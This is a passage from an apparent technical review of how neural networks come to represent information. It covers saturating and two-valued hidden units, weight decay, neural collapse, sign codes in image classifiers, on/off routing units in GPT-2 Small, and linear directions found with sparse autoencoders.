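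Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, trained a small tanh network to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. During training, the activations in its final three layers gathered at the two ends of their range. In a ReLU version, the share of activations at zero stayed roughly constant while the positive ones spread out without limit. They also gave a reason for weights to grow that does not depend on cross-entropy. A tanh network with small weights computes an almost linear function, so its weights must grow for it to learn a non-linear task.

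Saxe and colleagues also divided the activations into equal bins and measured how much information about the input the bins retained. This information fell late in training in the tanh network but not in the ReLU network. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the strongest fall for tanh, but also a fall for several activation functions without an upper limit. Such a fall is weak evidence for two-valued units. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly along the summed input, the fall disappeared from most layers of the tanh network. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that the measure tracks how tightly the activations for inputs of the same class cluster, and this clustering can happen even in a linear network.

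### What weight decay and early stopping change

Weight decay makes the best weight finite. If training adds a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the loss of the one-weight unit, the best w satisfies

1/(1 + e^w) = λw.

With λ = 0.0001, the best weight is about 7.2, and the unit outputs 0.999 for its class. The weight and output fall to about 3.4 and 0.97 with λ = 0.01, and to about 1.6 and 0.84 with λ = 0.1. The unit can therefore still saturate under a weak penalty, but a strong one keeps it in the graded part of its range.

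Early stopping has a similar effect. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights at each stopping time with the weights that a matching penalty would give. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45°. But the weights grow with the logarithm of training time, so stopping has to come very early to make much difference. For example, stopping after 1,000 steps instead of a million only halves the weights.

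The growth can also make a model's predicted probabilities less accurate. Wu and colleagues studied data with partly random labels and more weights than training examples. Gradient descent run to convergence fits the random labels, and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount. If training stops at a well-chosen time, they approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. These results cover models without hidden layers, so they support the argument about hidden units only by analogy.

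Goldfeld and colleagues trained the same kind of tanh network as Saxe and colleagues, with a little noise added to each unit's output. Without a penalty on the weights, the activation vectors in a three-unit layer moved to opposite corners of the cube of possible activations. With a penalty that pushed the weight vectors in each layer towards unit length and right angles to each other, most units did not saturate and no tight clusters formed. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it, so the network did not need a near-binary code for this task.

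### Neural collapse

Long training can also reduce a layer to a few points without giving any unit two levels. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, continuing well after the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly. They found four changes in the last layer, which they named neural collapse:

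- The activation vectors of each class converge on their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision comes down to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The second property describes a shape called a simplex. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). The means of two classes are opposite points, those of three form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a tetrahedron. With ten classes, any two means are about 96° apart.

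Papyan and colleagues write the class means as the columns of

M = αUM*, with M* = √(C/(C − 1)) × (I − J/C),

where I is the identity matrix and J is a C × C matrix of ones. The scale α can be any positive number, and U can be any matrix with UᵀU = I. U places the simplex in the layer's space and can rotate it freely, which is why neural collapse does not fix the values of single units.

With four classes, a layer that has collapsed completely can have units that take two values or units that take four. In a layer of three units, the classes can lie at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which form a tetrahedron at alternate corners of a cube. Each unit then takes two values, and each value covers two classes. In a layer of four units, M* itself is a local code, in which each unit takes the value 0.87 for one class and −0.29 for the other three. Most other rotations of the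 same tetrahedron give a unit four different values.

Conversely, a layer whose units have only two levels can still produce many different activation patterns. Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only the sign of each unit's activation in a digit classifier, and nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern.

### When networks collapse

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained over 3,900 networks and found that neural collapse needs weight decay, at least within a realistic training time. It also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Networks collapsed with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately. They did not collapse fully with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding weight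 decay to the gradient.

In one comparison on small images of clothing, the mismatch between output weights and class means fell by 75% with SGD and 80% with Adam, but only 45% with AdamW. The scatter within classes fell by at least 97% with all three. So with AdamW, the activation vectors clustered by class but did not form the regular simplex.

The sum of the output weight vectors is part of the reason. In a fully collapsed network this sum is zero, because the vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin. The cross-entropy gradient cannot change the sum, since whatever it adds to the weights of the correct class it subtracts from the others. Plain SGD with weight decay multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the weight decay strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the sum halves about every 14,000 steps, and with λ = 0 it never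 shrinks. Adam and AdamW rescale each weight's gradient separately, so the changes no longer cancel. For simplified versions of both, Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum converges to zero with Adam's form of weight decay if the step size also shrinks, but not with AdamW's.

Weight decay therefore hinders single units from saturating but helps the layer as a whole to collapse. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, found a similar dependence on weight decay in small networks learning modular arithmetic, which often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. The late clustering by class appeared sooner with more weight decay, and doubling the decay cut the delay by more than half. Without weight decay, the clustering did not appear in any of three runs.

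Researchers disagree about whether collapse is useful. Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on test images improved as collapse progressed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that an image classifier can collapse on its training images without collapsing on test images, and describes several settings where more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance.

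### Latent point collapse

A penalty on the activations can take a layer further, to two values per unit. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, inserted a linear layer just before the output of an image classifier. It had 64 units for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. They then trained the network with the loss

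L = cross-entropy + γ‖z‖²,

where z is the activation vector of the new layer. Cross-entropy pushes z away from the origin, in the direction that favours the correct class. The penalty pulls it back with a gradient of 2γz, which grows with distance, so the two balance at some radius.

This balance brings all images of a class to the same point. For given output weights, the loss depends on an image only through z and the class label. Cross-entropy is convex in z (it has no separate local minima) and the penalty is strictly convex, so their sum has exactly one minimum for each class. If the earlier layers are flexible enough, they can map every image of the class to this minimum. A larger γ keeps images closer to it, because an image whose remaining gradient has length g lies within g/(2γ) of the minimum.

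Sbailò and Ghiringhelli started with γ = 0.01 and raised it by 5% after each pass through the data until it reached one million. Because such a penalty shrinks the whole layer, the absolute spread of the activations is not very informative. A better measure is the distance from an image's point to the nearest other class mean, divided by its distance to its own class mean. On CIFAR-10, this ratio averaged 299 with the penalty and 3.1 in the same network without it.

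The histograms of single units also split into two narrow peaks, one on each side of zero. Each peak held several classes, but all the images of one class fell in the same peak. The table gives the distance between the centres of the two fitted Gaussians, divided by their average standard deviation:

| Linear layer (CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100) | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, lowest unit | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, lowest unit |
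|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 32 units, penalty | 30.7 | 18.7 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| 64 / 128 units, penalty | 19.8 | 11.5 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| 128 / 256 units, penalty | 16.9 | 9.4 | 28.3 | 22.4 |
| 64 / 128 units, no penalty | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The evenly spread activations in the earlier example scored about 3.5, so even the lowest-scoring units trained with the penalty are clearly two-valued. CIFAR-100 gives the stronger evidence, because each unit could have had up to 100 levels. But the scores come from training images, so they do not measure how cleanly the units split on new images.

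The class points therefore lie at corners of a hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli say they do not explain why. They suggest that the shrinking space makes it hard to keep the classes apart, and that the optimiser therefore maximises the distance between them along each dimension. But this does not explain why the dimensions should be those of the units. As in other linear layers, the loss does not favour the corners over a rotated version of them.

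The optimiser may be the cause. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli used AdamW, which, like Adam, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of unit axes. It tends to move all the weights by similar amounts, which could push the entries of z towards equal magnitudes. Repeating the experiment with SGD would test this.

With the penalty, the smallest change to a CIFAR-10 image that altered the network's answer rose from about 1% of the image's size to 59%, and accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.0%. But the penalty was strong and deliberately imposed, and without it the same layer showed no sign of two levels, even after 800 passes through the data.

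### Noise in the code layer

Adding noise to a unit's summed input also favours extreme values. *Semantic Hashing* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2007) used this noise to train an autoencoder for searching large document collections. The autoencoder compressed the counts of 2,000 words in a document into a short code, such as 32 bits, and reconstructed the counts from it. The code served as a memory address. Similar documents had similar codes, so a search could look up the addresses that differed from the query's by a few bits. This requires two-valued codes, but the code layer consisted of sigmoid units, whose outputs can also take intermediate values.

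During the last stage of training, Salakhutdinov and Hinton added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the summed input of each code unit. If the input without noise is 0, noise of one standard deviation moves the output to 0.02 or 0.98, so the output carries almost no information to the later layers. If the input is 12, the same noise leaves the output between 0.9997 and 1. A unit can therefore send a reliable signal by having a large positive input for some documents and a large negative one for others. With inputs of 2 and −2, the noise would reverse the sign 31% of the time, but with 12 and −12 it would do so about 0.13% of the time.

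The noise drives activations towards two values only in combination with the sigmoid. A linear unit could keep any number of levels distinct despite the noise by spacing them far apart. In a sigmoid unit, levels far from zero all give outputs near 0 or 1, and the noise makes the levels in between hard to tell apart.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton drew the noise for each document once and kept it fixed, so it would not disturb their optimiser. The network could not learn these noise values because there were far more of them than weights. After training, the summed inputs had moved to the extremes, and a cut-off at 0.1 turned the outputs into bits. The published histograms compare the code before and after this last stage of training, so they do not separate the effect of the noise from that of the other training. Salakhutdinov and Hinton also tried penalising intermediate values directly, but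 noise worked better. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues report in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that Krizhevsky later found it easier to use units that randomly output 0 or 1 during training.

Weak noise does not have this effect. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the outputs of tanh units in a digit classifier. Noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 barely changed the number of errors or how the layers represented the images. At 0.5, the average number of errors rose from 50 to 2,200.

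### Continuous targets

When the target is a quantity, an output can be too large as well as too small: if the target is 0.7, an output of 0.9 is as wrong as one of 0.5. Soudry and colleagues note that squared error, unlike cross-entropy, has a minimum at finite weights. In a linear model that can fit the data in many ways, gradient descent from zero weights finds the shortest weight vector that fits. Training on a continuous target therefore lacks the constant pressure towards larger weights.

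The targets matter more than the formula for the loss. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single tanh unit with squared error to output −1 for the inputs −3, −1 and 1, and 1 for the input 3. No finite summed input makes a tanh unit output exactly −1 or 1, so the weight w kept growing, with a bias of about −2.3w. At w = 0.3, the four outputs would be −0.92, −0.76, −0.37 and 0.21. At w = 3, the first three would be below −0.999 and the last would be 0.97. Targets of −0.9 and 0.9 would not have kept w growing, since a tanh unit reaches them at summed inputs of about −1.5 and 1.5.

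This also helps explain why the encoder networks of Rumelhart and Chan often found binary codes although their task was reconstruction. Their targets were patterns of zeros and ones, which a sigmoid output likewise reaches only in the limit. An autoencoder that reconstructs graded quantities can benefit from a graded code, because a two-valued unit can carry at most one bit. According to a recorded lecture, also titled *Semantic Hashing*, code units stay in the middle of their range without added noise, so that they can convey as much as possible about the word counts.

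Linear networks, which don't saturate, allow a rough comparison of class labels and continuous targets. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the activation vectors of a linear network trained on two classes gathered into several clusters. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks to predict a continuous quantity and found no loss of information about the input, even with five hidden layers. The targets may not be the only cause of this difference, because the classifier received a fixed set of patterns while the regression networks received continuously varying inputs.

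## How much of a network's answer depends on which units are on?

Even when a layer's activations are graded, later layers may respond mainly to which units are positive and hardly at all to how large the activations are. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sign Code* that large image classifiers work this way. Their experiments show that the signs carry a great deal of information about the class, but it is less clear that the network ignores the sizes of the activations.

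### Sign, magnitude and cells

Göring and colleagues split the output h of each unit into a sign S, which is +1 or −1, and a magnitude M:

h = S · M, with M = |h|.

An output of exactly zero counts as −1. The split suits activation functions whose output has the same sign as the summed input, such as ReLU, GELU, tanh and SiLU (the input times its sigmoid). A sigmoid unit's output is always positive, so its sign must be taken from the summed input instead, which is equivalent to thresholding the output at 0.5.

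| Function | Output for a summed input of 2 | Output for a summed input of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.00 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.95 | −0.05 |
| SiLU | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| Tanh | 0.96 | −0.96 |

All four functions give the same signs, but only tanh gives the same magnitude on both sides of zero. With the other three, a unit with a negative sign contributes little or nothing to the next layer.

Each unit's summed input is zero along a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of the lines in the encoder networks with two hidden units. The sign of that input depends on which side of the hyperplane the previous layer's activation vector lies. The hyperplanes of all the units divide the space of these vectors into cells, each with its own sign code. The magnitudes of the summed inputs give the vector's position within its cell.

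Networks with the same weights have the same sign code in the first hidden layer under all four functions. Deeper layers receive different inputs under each function, so their signs can differ, though Göring and colleagues say that the networks' sign codes are the same.

### Classifying images by their signs

To find out how much the signs reveal about the class, Göring and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers, one for each combination of three architectures, four activation functions, three datasets, five training-set sizes and three random starts. The architectures were plain feed-forward networks, vision transformers and ResNets, which add the input of each block of layers to its output.

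They then recorded the sign code of the last hidden layer for every training image. To classify a test image, they found the 15 training images whose codes differed from its own in the fewest units, and chose the most common class among them. This method uses neither magnitudes nor the network's own outputs.

In large networks, the method was about as accurate as the network itself, whatever the architecture, activation function or dataset. Göring and colleagues also varied the depth and width of SiLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two error rates was large in shallow or narrow networks, but fell below three percentage points in networks that were both deep and wide enough. The networks were far from neural collapse, so the result does not depend on each class's activations having shrunk to a point.

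The gap between a network's accuracy and the accuracy obtained from its units' signs does not always shrink smoothly as networks grow. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a plain network with eight layers of 256 units scored 81.7%, and using only the signs gave 80.9%. Widening the layers to 1,024 units increased the gap, with scores of 82.6% and 78.0%. Adding two more layers of that width narrowed it again, to 83.0% and 82.6%. Even when two classifiers have the same error rate, their answers can differ because they may make mistakes on different images.

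A second analysis compared the answers directly. The output for class c is

f_c = Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ Mⱼ + b_c,

where w_cj is the weight from unit j to that output and b_c is a constant. Göring and colleagues replaced each magnitude with the unit's average magnitude for that sign, so that the output depended only on the signs. In deep, wide SiLU networks, this changed the answer for fewer than 10% of images.

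Width helps because deviations from the average magnitudes partly cancel. If each of d units adds slightly more to the correct class's score than to the others, their combined contribution grows in proportion to d, while the sum of the deviations grows only with √d if they are independent. Göring and colleagues derived a bound from this using Z, the lead that the signs alone give the network's chosen class over its closest rival, divided by the typical size of the deviations. With C classes, the share of changed answers is at most (C − 1) times the average of 1/Z². If Z were 10 for every image in a ten-class problem, at most 9% of answers could change. For tanh networks Z was only about 0.5, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

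A network's output can depend mostly on which units are on even when their activations are graded. Suppose 1,000 units are on, each with an activation drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 2, and an output adds them up. The total is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 18, so replacing every activation with 1 typically changes it by only about 2%.

The signs can also contain less information than their number suggests. In networks with at least 512 units per layer, most units had the same sign for nearly every image. Such a unit adds almost nothing to the sign code, so nearly all the information it carries about the image must be in its magnitude.

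### Signs can record position

The nearest-neighbour result also fits the spatial account. If each unit's weights point in a random direction and it has no bias, its hyperplane passes through the origin. For two activation vectors in the previous layer, separated by an angle θ, the hyperplane meets the plane containing them in a line through the origin, and every orientation of that line is equally likely. The unit gives the vectors different signs only if the line passes between them, which has probability θ/π, with θ in radians. On average, the vectors therefore differ in that share of their signs.

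At 60°, the expected share p is one third. With n independent units, the share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.015 for 1,024 units:

| Angle between the vectors | Expected share of differing signs | Units that differ, out of 1,024 | Standard deviation of the share | Equivalent error in the angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.056 | 57 | 0.007 | 1.3° |
| 30° | 0.167 | 171 | 0.012 | 2.1° |
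| 60° | 0.333 | 341 | 0.015 | 2.7° |
| 90° | 0.500 | 512 | 0.016 | 2.8° |

The number of differing signs therefore gives the angle between two vectors to within a few degrees, and the nearest neighbours by sign are roughly the nearest by angle. The signs can be a digitised record of position, much as in coarse coding. Göring and colleagues use the same formula to justify a method of shortening long sign codes.

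If the spatial account is right, signs should also work better in wider networks. When the true angle is 60°, the estimate from signs is off by about 11° with 64 units and 1.3° with 4,096. A gap that shrinks with width is therefore not evidence against the spatial account. A comparison with nearest neighbours found from the full activation vectors would be more informative, but Göring and colleagues don't report one.

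The record of which units are on is incomplete because it leaves out the vector's length. If the units have no bias, doubling a vector changes none of the signs. Biases move the hyperplanes away from the origin, so some hyperplanes can separate a short vector from a longer one in the same direction.

### Where training puts the boundaries

Two earlier lines of work show how learned hyperplanes differ from random ones. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded which ReLU units were on across all the hidden layers of a network. Almost every training image had its own pattern, and images of the same class had similar patterns. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only these patterns was 98.6% to 99.5% accurate. He, Lei and colleagues compared the patterns to hash codes, short codes that a computer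 uses to look up an item.

The patterns stopped being unique when the inputs were random points instead of images. In small networks, the number of distinct patterns was less than a fifth of the number of random points. He and colleagues concluded that training makes the cells small around the data and leaves them large elsewhere. But their random points came from a ball of radius 1, whereas a digit image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a length of about 9. The random points were therefore much closer together than the images, which could explain part of the difference.

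Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, examined each layer separately. In the early layers of their ReLU networks, most units were on for some images from several classes. Deeper in the network, each unit was on for nearly all the images of a class or for none of them. The number of different on/off patterns in a layer also fell with depth, from about one per image to about one per class, as *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* later confirmed. The study by He and colleagues still found a unique pattern for almost every image because it combined all the layers.

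Davel and colleagues trace the change to the way ReLU networks learn. An image affects a unit's incoming weights only if it switches that unit on. Training therefore adjusts each unit's weights to help classify the images that already switch it on, and the adjustment changes which images do so. The researchers describe the result as two systems that share the same weights. The discrete system determines which images switch each unit on, and the continuous system adjusts the unit's response to those images. They found that a classifier could use either system.

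The decision trees in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* show that the on/off code becomes much simpler in later layers. Each tree classified digits by checking whether particular units in one layer were on. The tree for the first layer needed 4,682 checks and was 89.6% accurate on test images. The tree for the tenth layer needed only nine, the fewest that can separate ten classes, and was 97.8% accurate, about the same as the network.

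Signs in late layers can therefore work as class labels, whereas signs in early layers carry more detail about the individual image. But even one sign pattern per class is compatible with the spatial account, because a hyperplane rarely separates vectors that lie close together. A direct test would compare pairs of images whose vectors are the same angle apart. If same-class pairs differ in far fewer signs than different-class pairs, the boundaries follow the categories. If both kinds of pair differ in about the same number, the signs mostly reflect position.

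### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

The signs could carry information that the network doesn't use, so Göring and colleagues also changed the activations and measured the effect on accuracy. They tested plain networks trained on SVHN and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with each of the four activation functions.

The first test reversed the signs of randomly chosen units in every hidden layer and kept their magnitudes. Reversing 20% of the signs brought accuracy close to chance, about 10%, in all eight cases.

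In the second, they kept the signs and replaced the magnitudes with random numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with the minus signs removed. With every magnitude in every layer replaced, the ResNets still classified 93–95% of images correctly. The plain networks lost more:

| Activation function | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Part of the output that ignores the sign, for a summed input of size 1 |
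|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 36 | 0.50 |
| GELU | about 34 | 0.34 |
| SiLU | about 32 | 0.23 |
| Tanh | about 2 | 0 |

The last column is the average of the outputs for 1 and −1. Göring and colleagues argue that the sign code does not capture this average, so functions with a larger average should lose more accuracy. The functions follow that order, but the size of the loss does not closely match the size of the average. SiLU's average is less than half of ReLU's, yet SiLU lost almost as much accuracy.

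The replacement magnitudes may account for some of the loss. They average 0.8 for both signs, but ReLU, GELU and SiLU units with a negative sign normally output values close to zero. Taken literally, the formula h = S · M gives an off ReLU unit an output of about −0.8, which no ReLU can produce. A fairer test would draw each unit's magnitude from its own usual values for that sign.

The larger problem is that the two tests treat later layers differently. When Göring and colleagues reversed signs, the errors spread through the network. When they randomised magnitudes, they reset the signs at every layer to those saved from a normal run, because random magnitudes would otherwise have changed later signs too. But the normal run used the correct magnitudes to compute those signs, so the test cannot show that the network could have computed them without the magnitudes.

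When every magnitude in a plain network is replaced, the last hidden layer keeps its signs from the normal run but gets new random magnitudes, so the replacements in earlier layers cannot affect the answer. The test therefore measures whether the output weights can identify the class from the last layer's signs. In a wide layer, the random magnitudes largely average out. ResNets also average each feature over several positions in the image before the output, which may help explain why they lost so little, although Göring and colleagues attribute the small loss to the connections that carry each block's input forward.

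Restoring the signs could matter because, by a rough calculation, reversing 20% of them changes an activation vector within one layer about as much as replacing all its magnitudes. Reversing the signs turns the vector by about 53°, and replacing the magnitudes turns it by about 50° if the original activations follow a bell curve centred on zero.

If the magnitudes are all equal and the next layer's hyperplanes are random, a turn of 53° changes about 30% of the next layer's signs. Reversing another 20% at random in each layer brings the total to 38% in the second layer, 45% in the third and 48% in the fourth. At 50%, the new signs would be unrelated to the old ones. Randomising the magnitudes would change about 28% of the next layer's signs if those signs were not restored. Trained networks may resist such changes better than random ones, but the difference in accuracy could still come largely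 from letting errors build up in the sign test and removing them in the magnitude test.

Classification also suits a code that records only which units are on, because the answer depends only on which output is largest. Doubling every activation in the last hidden layer doubles each output, apart from its bias term, and usually leaves the answer the same. The same doubling would change the answer of a network that estimates a distance. Göring and colleagues tested only small image classifiers and left regression, language models and larger networks to future work.

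### Pushing apart the codes of one class

Göring and colleagues also tested whether networks need similar sign codes within a class to classify new images. For each training image, they measured what share of its five nearest neighbours by sign code belonged to the same class. Networks with higher shares tended to be more accurate on test images (rank correlation 0.83).

They then trained networks with a penalty on similar codes within a class:

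L_rep = average of (gᵢ · gⱼ)² over pairs of images i and j from the same class.

For ReLU, GELU and SiLU networks, the vector g contains a steep sigmoid of each unit's summed input, scaled so that g has length 1. The entries for units that are off are close to zero, so the penalty is smaller when two images switch on different units.

With the penalty, a SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 units still classified 97% of its SVHN training images correctly, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. Only 34% of an image's nearest neighbours now belonged to its own class. ReLU and GELU networks showed the same pattern. Tanh networks, for which the penalty used signs instead of on/off states, were less affected.

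The network can therefore memorise images without giving each class a common code, but it then generalises poorly. But the penalty also changes the positions of the activation vectors. If two images switch on entirely different ReLU units, their vectors have a dot product of zero and so are at right angles, the largest angle possible when no entry is negative. The penalty thus pushes images of the same class apart in space as well as in their signs. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect related properties, and the spatial account would predict the same drop in accuracy.

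### Replacing activations with two values

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik removed the magnitudes from an image classifier's features by replacing every positive activation with 1. A new linear classifier trained on these features was almost as accurate as one trained on the originals. This shows that the on/off pattern contained most of the class information, but not that the original network relied on it.

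Binarising hidden units without retraining lowers accuracy much more in some networks than in others. Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, binarised the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 38.0%. Part of the loss came from giving every active unit the same value, since a unit that usually outputs 0.1 and one that usually outputs 10 both became 1. Retraining the output layer can correct for this, but it raised accuracy only to 62.4%, so the magnitudes held class information that the new output layer could not recover from the on/off states. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, binarising the last hidden layer lowered another network's accuracy by only three points.

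Binarising every layer at once reduced accuracy to 18.2% in the CIFAR-10 network and to chance in the ImageNet network. In both networks, errors spread through the layers without stored signs to correct them, and later layers could not adapt because there was no retraining.

Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, binarised one layer at a time and retrained all the layers above it. They used a different cut-off from the other studies. A unit counted as on only if its summed input was at least the average of its positive values, and its output was then that average. Otherwise it was zero. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10:

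| Network | Original | First layer binarised | A middle layer binarised | A late layer binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer feed-forward network | 64.7% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| AlexNet-style network | 83.3% | 82.0% | 82.4% | 82.7% |
| Inception | 91.3% | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| ResNet | 93.2% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

The losses were small everywhere and smallest in late layers, which fits the finding that late units respond to whole classes. Blot and colleagues concluded that a binary variable could hold most of the class information in each unit. Their experiment supports a weaker claim about the whole layer, because many binary units together can record a graded quantity. Their cut-off also turned weakly active units off, so the on/off pattern that worked was not the sign code. Several ways of dividing a layer's activations into on and off may work if the later layers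 can adapt to them.

### On/off routing in a language model

Balogh (2026) argues in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* that the feed-forward layers of the language model GPT-2 Small use an on/off code to select which tokens need non-linear processing, while the signals they process remain graded. The model has 12 feed-forward layers, each with 3,072 hidden units. Balogh ran it on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted a unit as on when its GELU output exceeded 0.1.

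For each layer, Balogh found the linear function that best predicted the feed-forward output from its input, and used the prediction error to measure how non-linear the processing of each token was. In the last layer, unit 2123 was on for 80.7% of the most non-linear 5% of tokens but only 0.4% of the most linear quarter. Seven other units were on for 75–99% of the most linear tokens but only 16–26% of the most non-linear ones.

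Unit 2123 was rarely on together with any of these seven "default-on" units. Among tokens that switched on at least one unit of a pair, 93–98% switched on only one. A high percentage is expected even by chance, because unit 2123 was on for just 11.3% of all tokens. For one of the pairs, two independent units with the same rates would have given 89%. In a control, 22% of randomly chosen groups of units had a higher average than the real group.

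The number of default-on units that were active gave a clearer pattern:

| Default-on units active | Tokens with unit 2123 on | Average length of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
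| 7 | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The last column shows the effect of Balogh's setting the whole feed-forward output to zero for the tokens in each row. Removing this output did over four times as much harm when none of the seven default-on units was active as when all of them were. The units therefore indicate how much the layer matters for a token. Setting only unit 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so that unit signals non-linear processing without causing it.

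None of 1,000 random groups of eight units came close to the range in the second column. But this comparison favors the real units, which Balogh picked because they differed most between linear and non-linear tokens. An untrained copy of GPT-2 showed no pattern, but Balogh tested the units with the same index numbers there instead of searching for the best ones. A fairer control would repeat the search in each case.

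In the table, the length of the output and the harm to performance from removing it also change step by step, rather than all at once, as more units come on. Together, the seven on/off units resemble Tversky's code for loudness, in which each additional feature marks a higher level. They may therefore represent a graded quantity, how much non-linear processing a token needs.

Balogh compared binary and graded versions of eight units that distinguished slightly non-linear tokens from linear ones. The binary version was 79.2% accurate at predicting whether a token was among the most non-linear quarter, and the graded version was 78.8% accurate. Always answering "no" would have been about 75% accurate, so neither version predicted much, and the comparison is a weak test of what binarisation loses. The graded version explained 36% of the variance in the length of the layer's output, and the binary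 version explained 22%. Balogh therefore concludes that the magnitudes are essential too.

Results for different cut-offs suggest that the units are not nearly binary for most tokens, although Balogh also describes them that way. On average, the default-on units exceeded 0.1 for 74.5% of tokens, 0.5 for 50.9% and 1 for 23.4%, so about half of all tokens produced activations between 0.1 and 1. If each unit's activations clustered tightly around two values, most changes to the cut-off would hardly affect these shares. Unit 2123 was off for most tokens, but when it was on, its activations also varied widely.

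Balogh found similar groups of units in some other layers of GPT-2 Small, mostly in the second half of the network, but not in the two larger GPT-2 models. The search in those models reused the unit numbers from GPT-2 Small, but units with the same number in different models have different weights and can't be expected to play the same role. The larger models may therefore have routing units that this test could not find. Balogh also suggests that small models may switch sharply because they are too narrow for smoother processing, in which case the pattern would weaken as models grow.

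## How do networks represent quantities that vary continuously?

In GPT-2 Small, the number of active default-on units tracked how much non-linear processing a token needed. Language models also have to represent continuous quantities in the world, such as ages, temperatures and colours. A network could encode such a quantity as the strength of one feature, as a position along a curve, or as a pattern over many features that each cover part of the range. A curve and a set of overlapping features can describe the same activations, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

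### A concept as a direction

Much of the research on the inside of language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept has a direction in a layer's activation space, and that the concept's strength is a coefficient on that direction. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) expresses this as a weighted sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ,

where x is the activation vector, vᵢ is the direction for concept i, and fᵢ is its coefficient. For any one input, most coefficients are zero. A non-zero coefficient marks a concept as present, as on the feature account, but the size of the coefficient can also carry a graded quantity.

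*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has a direction in its activation space, from a weak version, in which some features do. A lot of evidence supports the weak version. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write about the bridge more often.

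Whether a concept looks linear can depend on how researchers define it. In a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without a list of concepts to start from. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vectors from a few features at a time. In the form that *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses for its experiments, it computes

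z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c,

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N).

Each zᵢ is the activation of one feature, and column i of D is that feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector x̂. The second penalises activations, so most features stay at zero for any one input. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activations. The number of features, N, is usually several times the number of dimensions in the layer.

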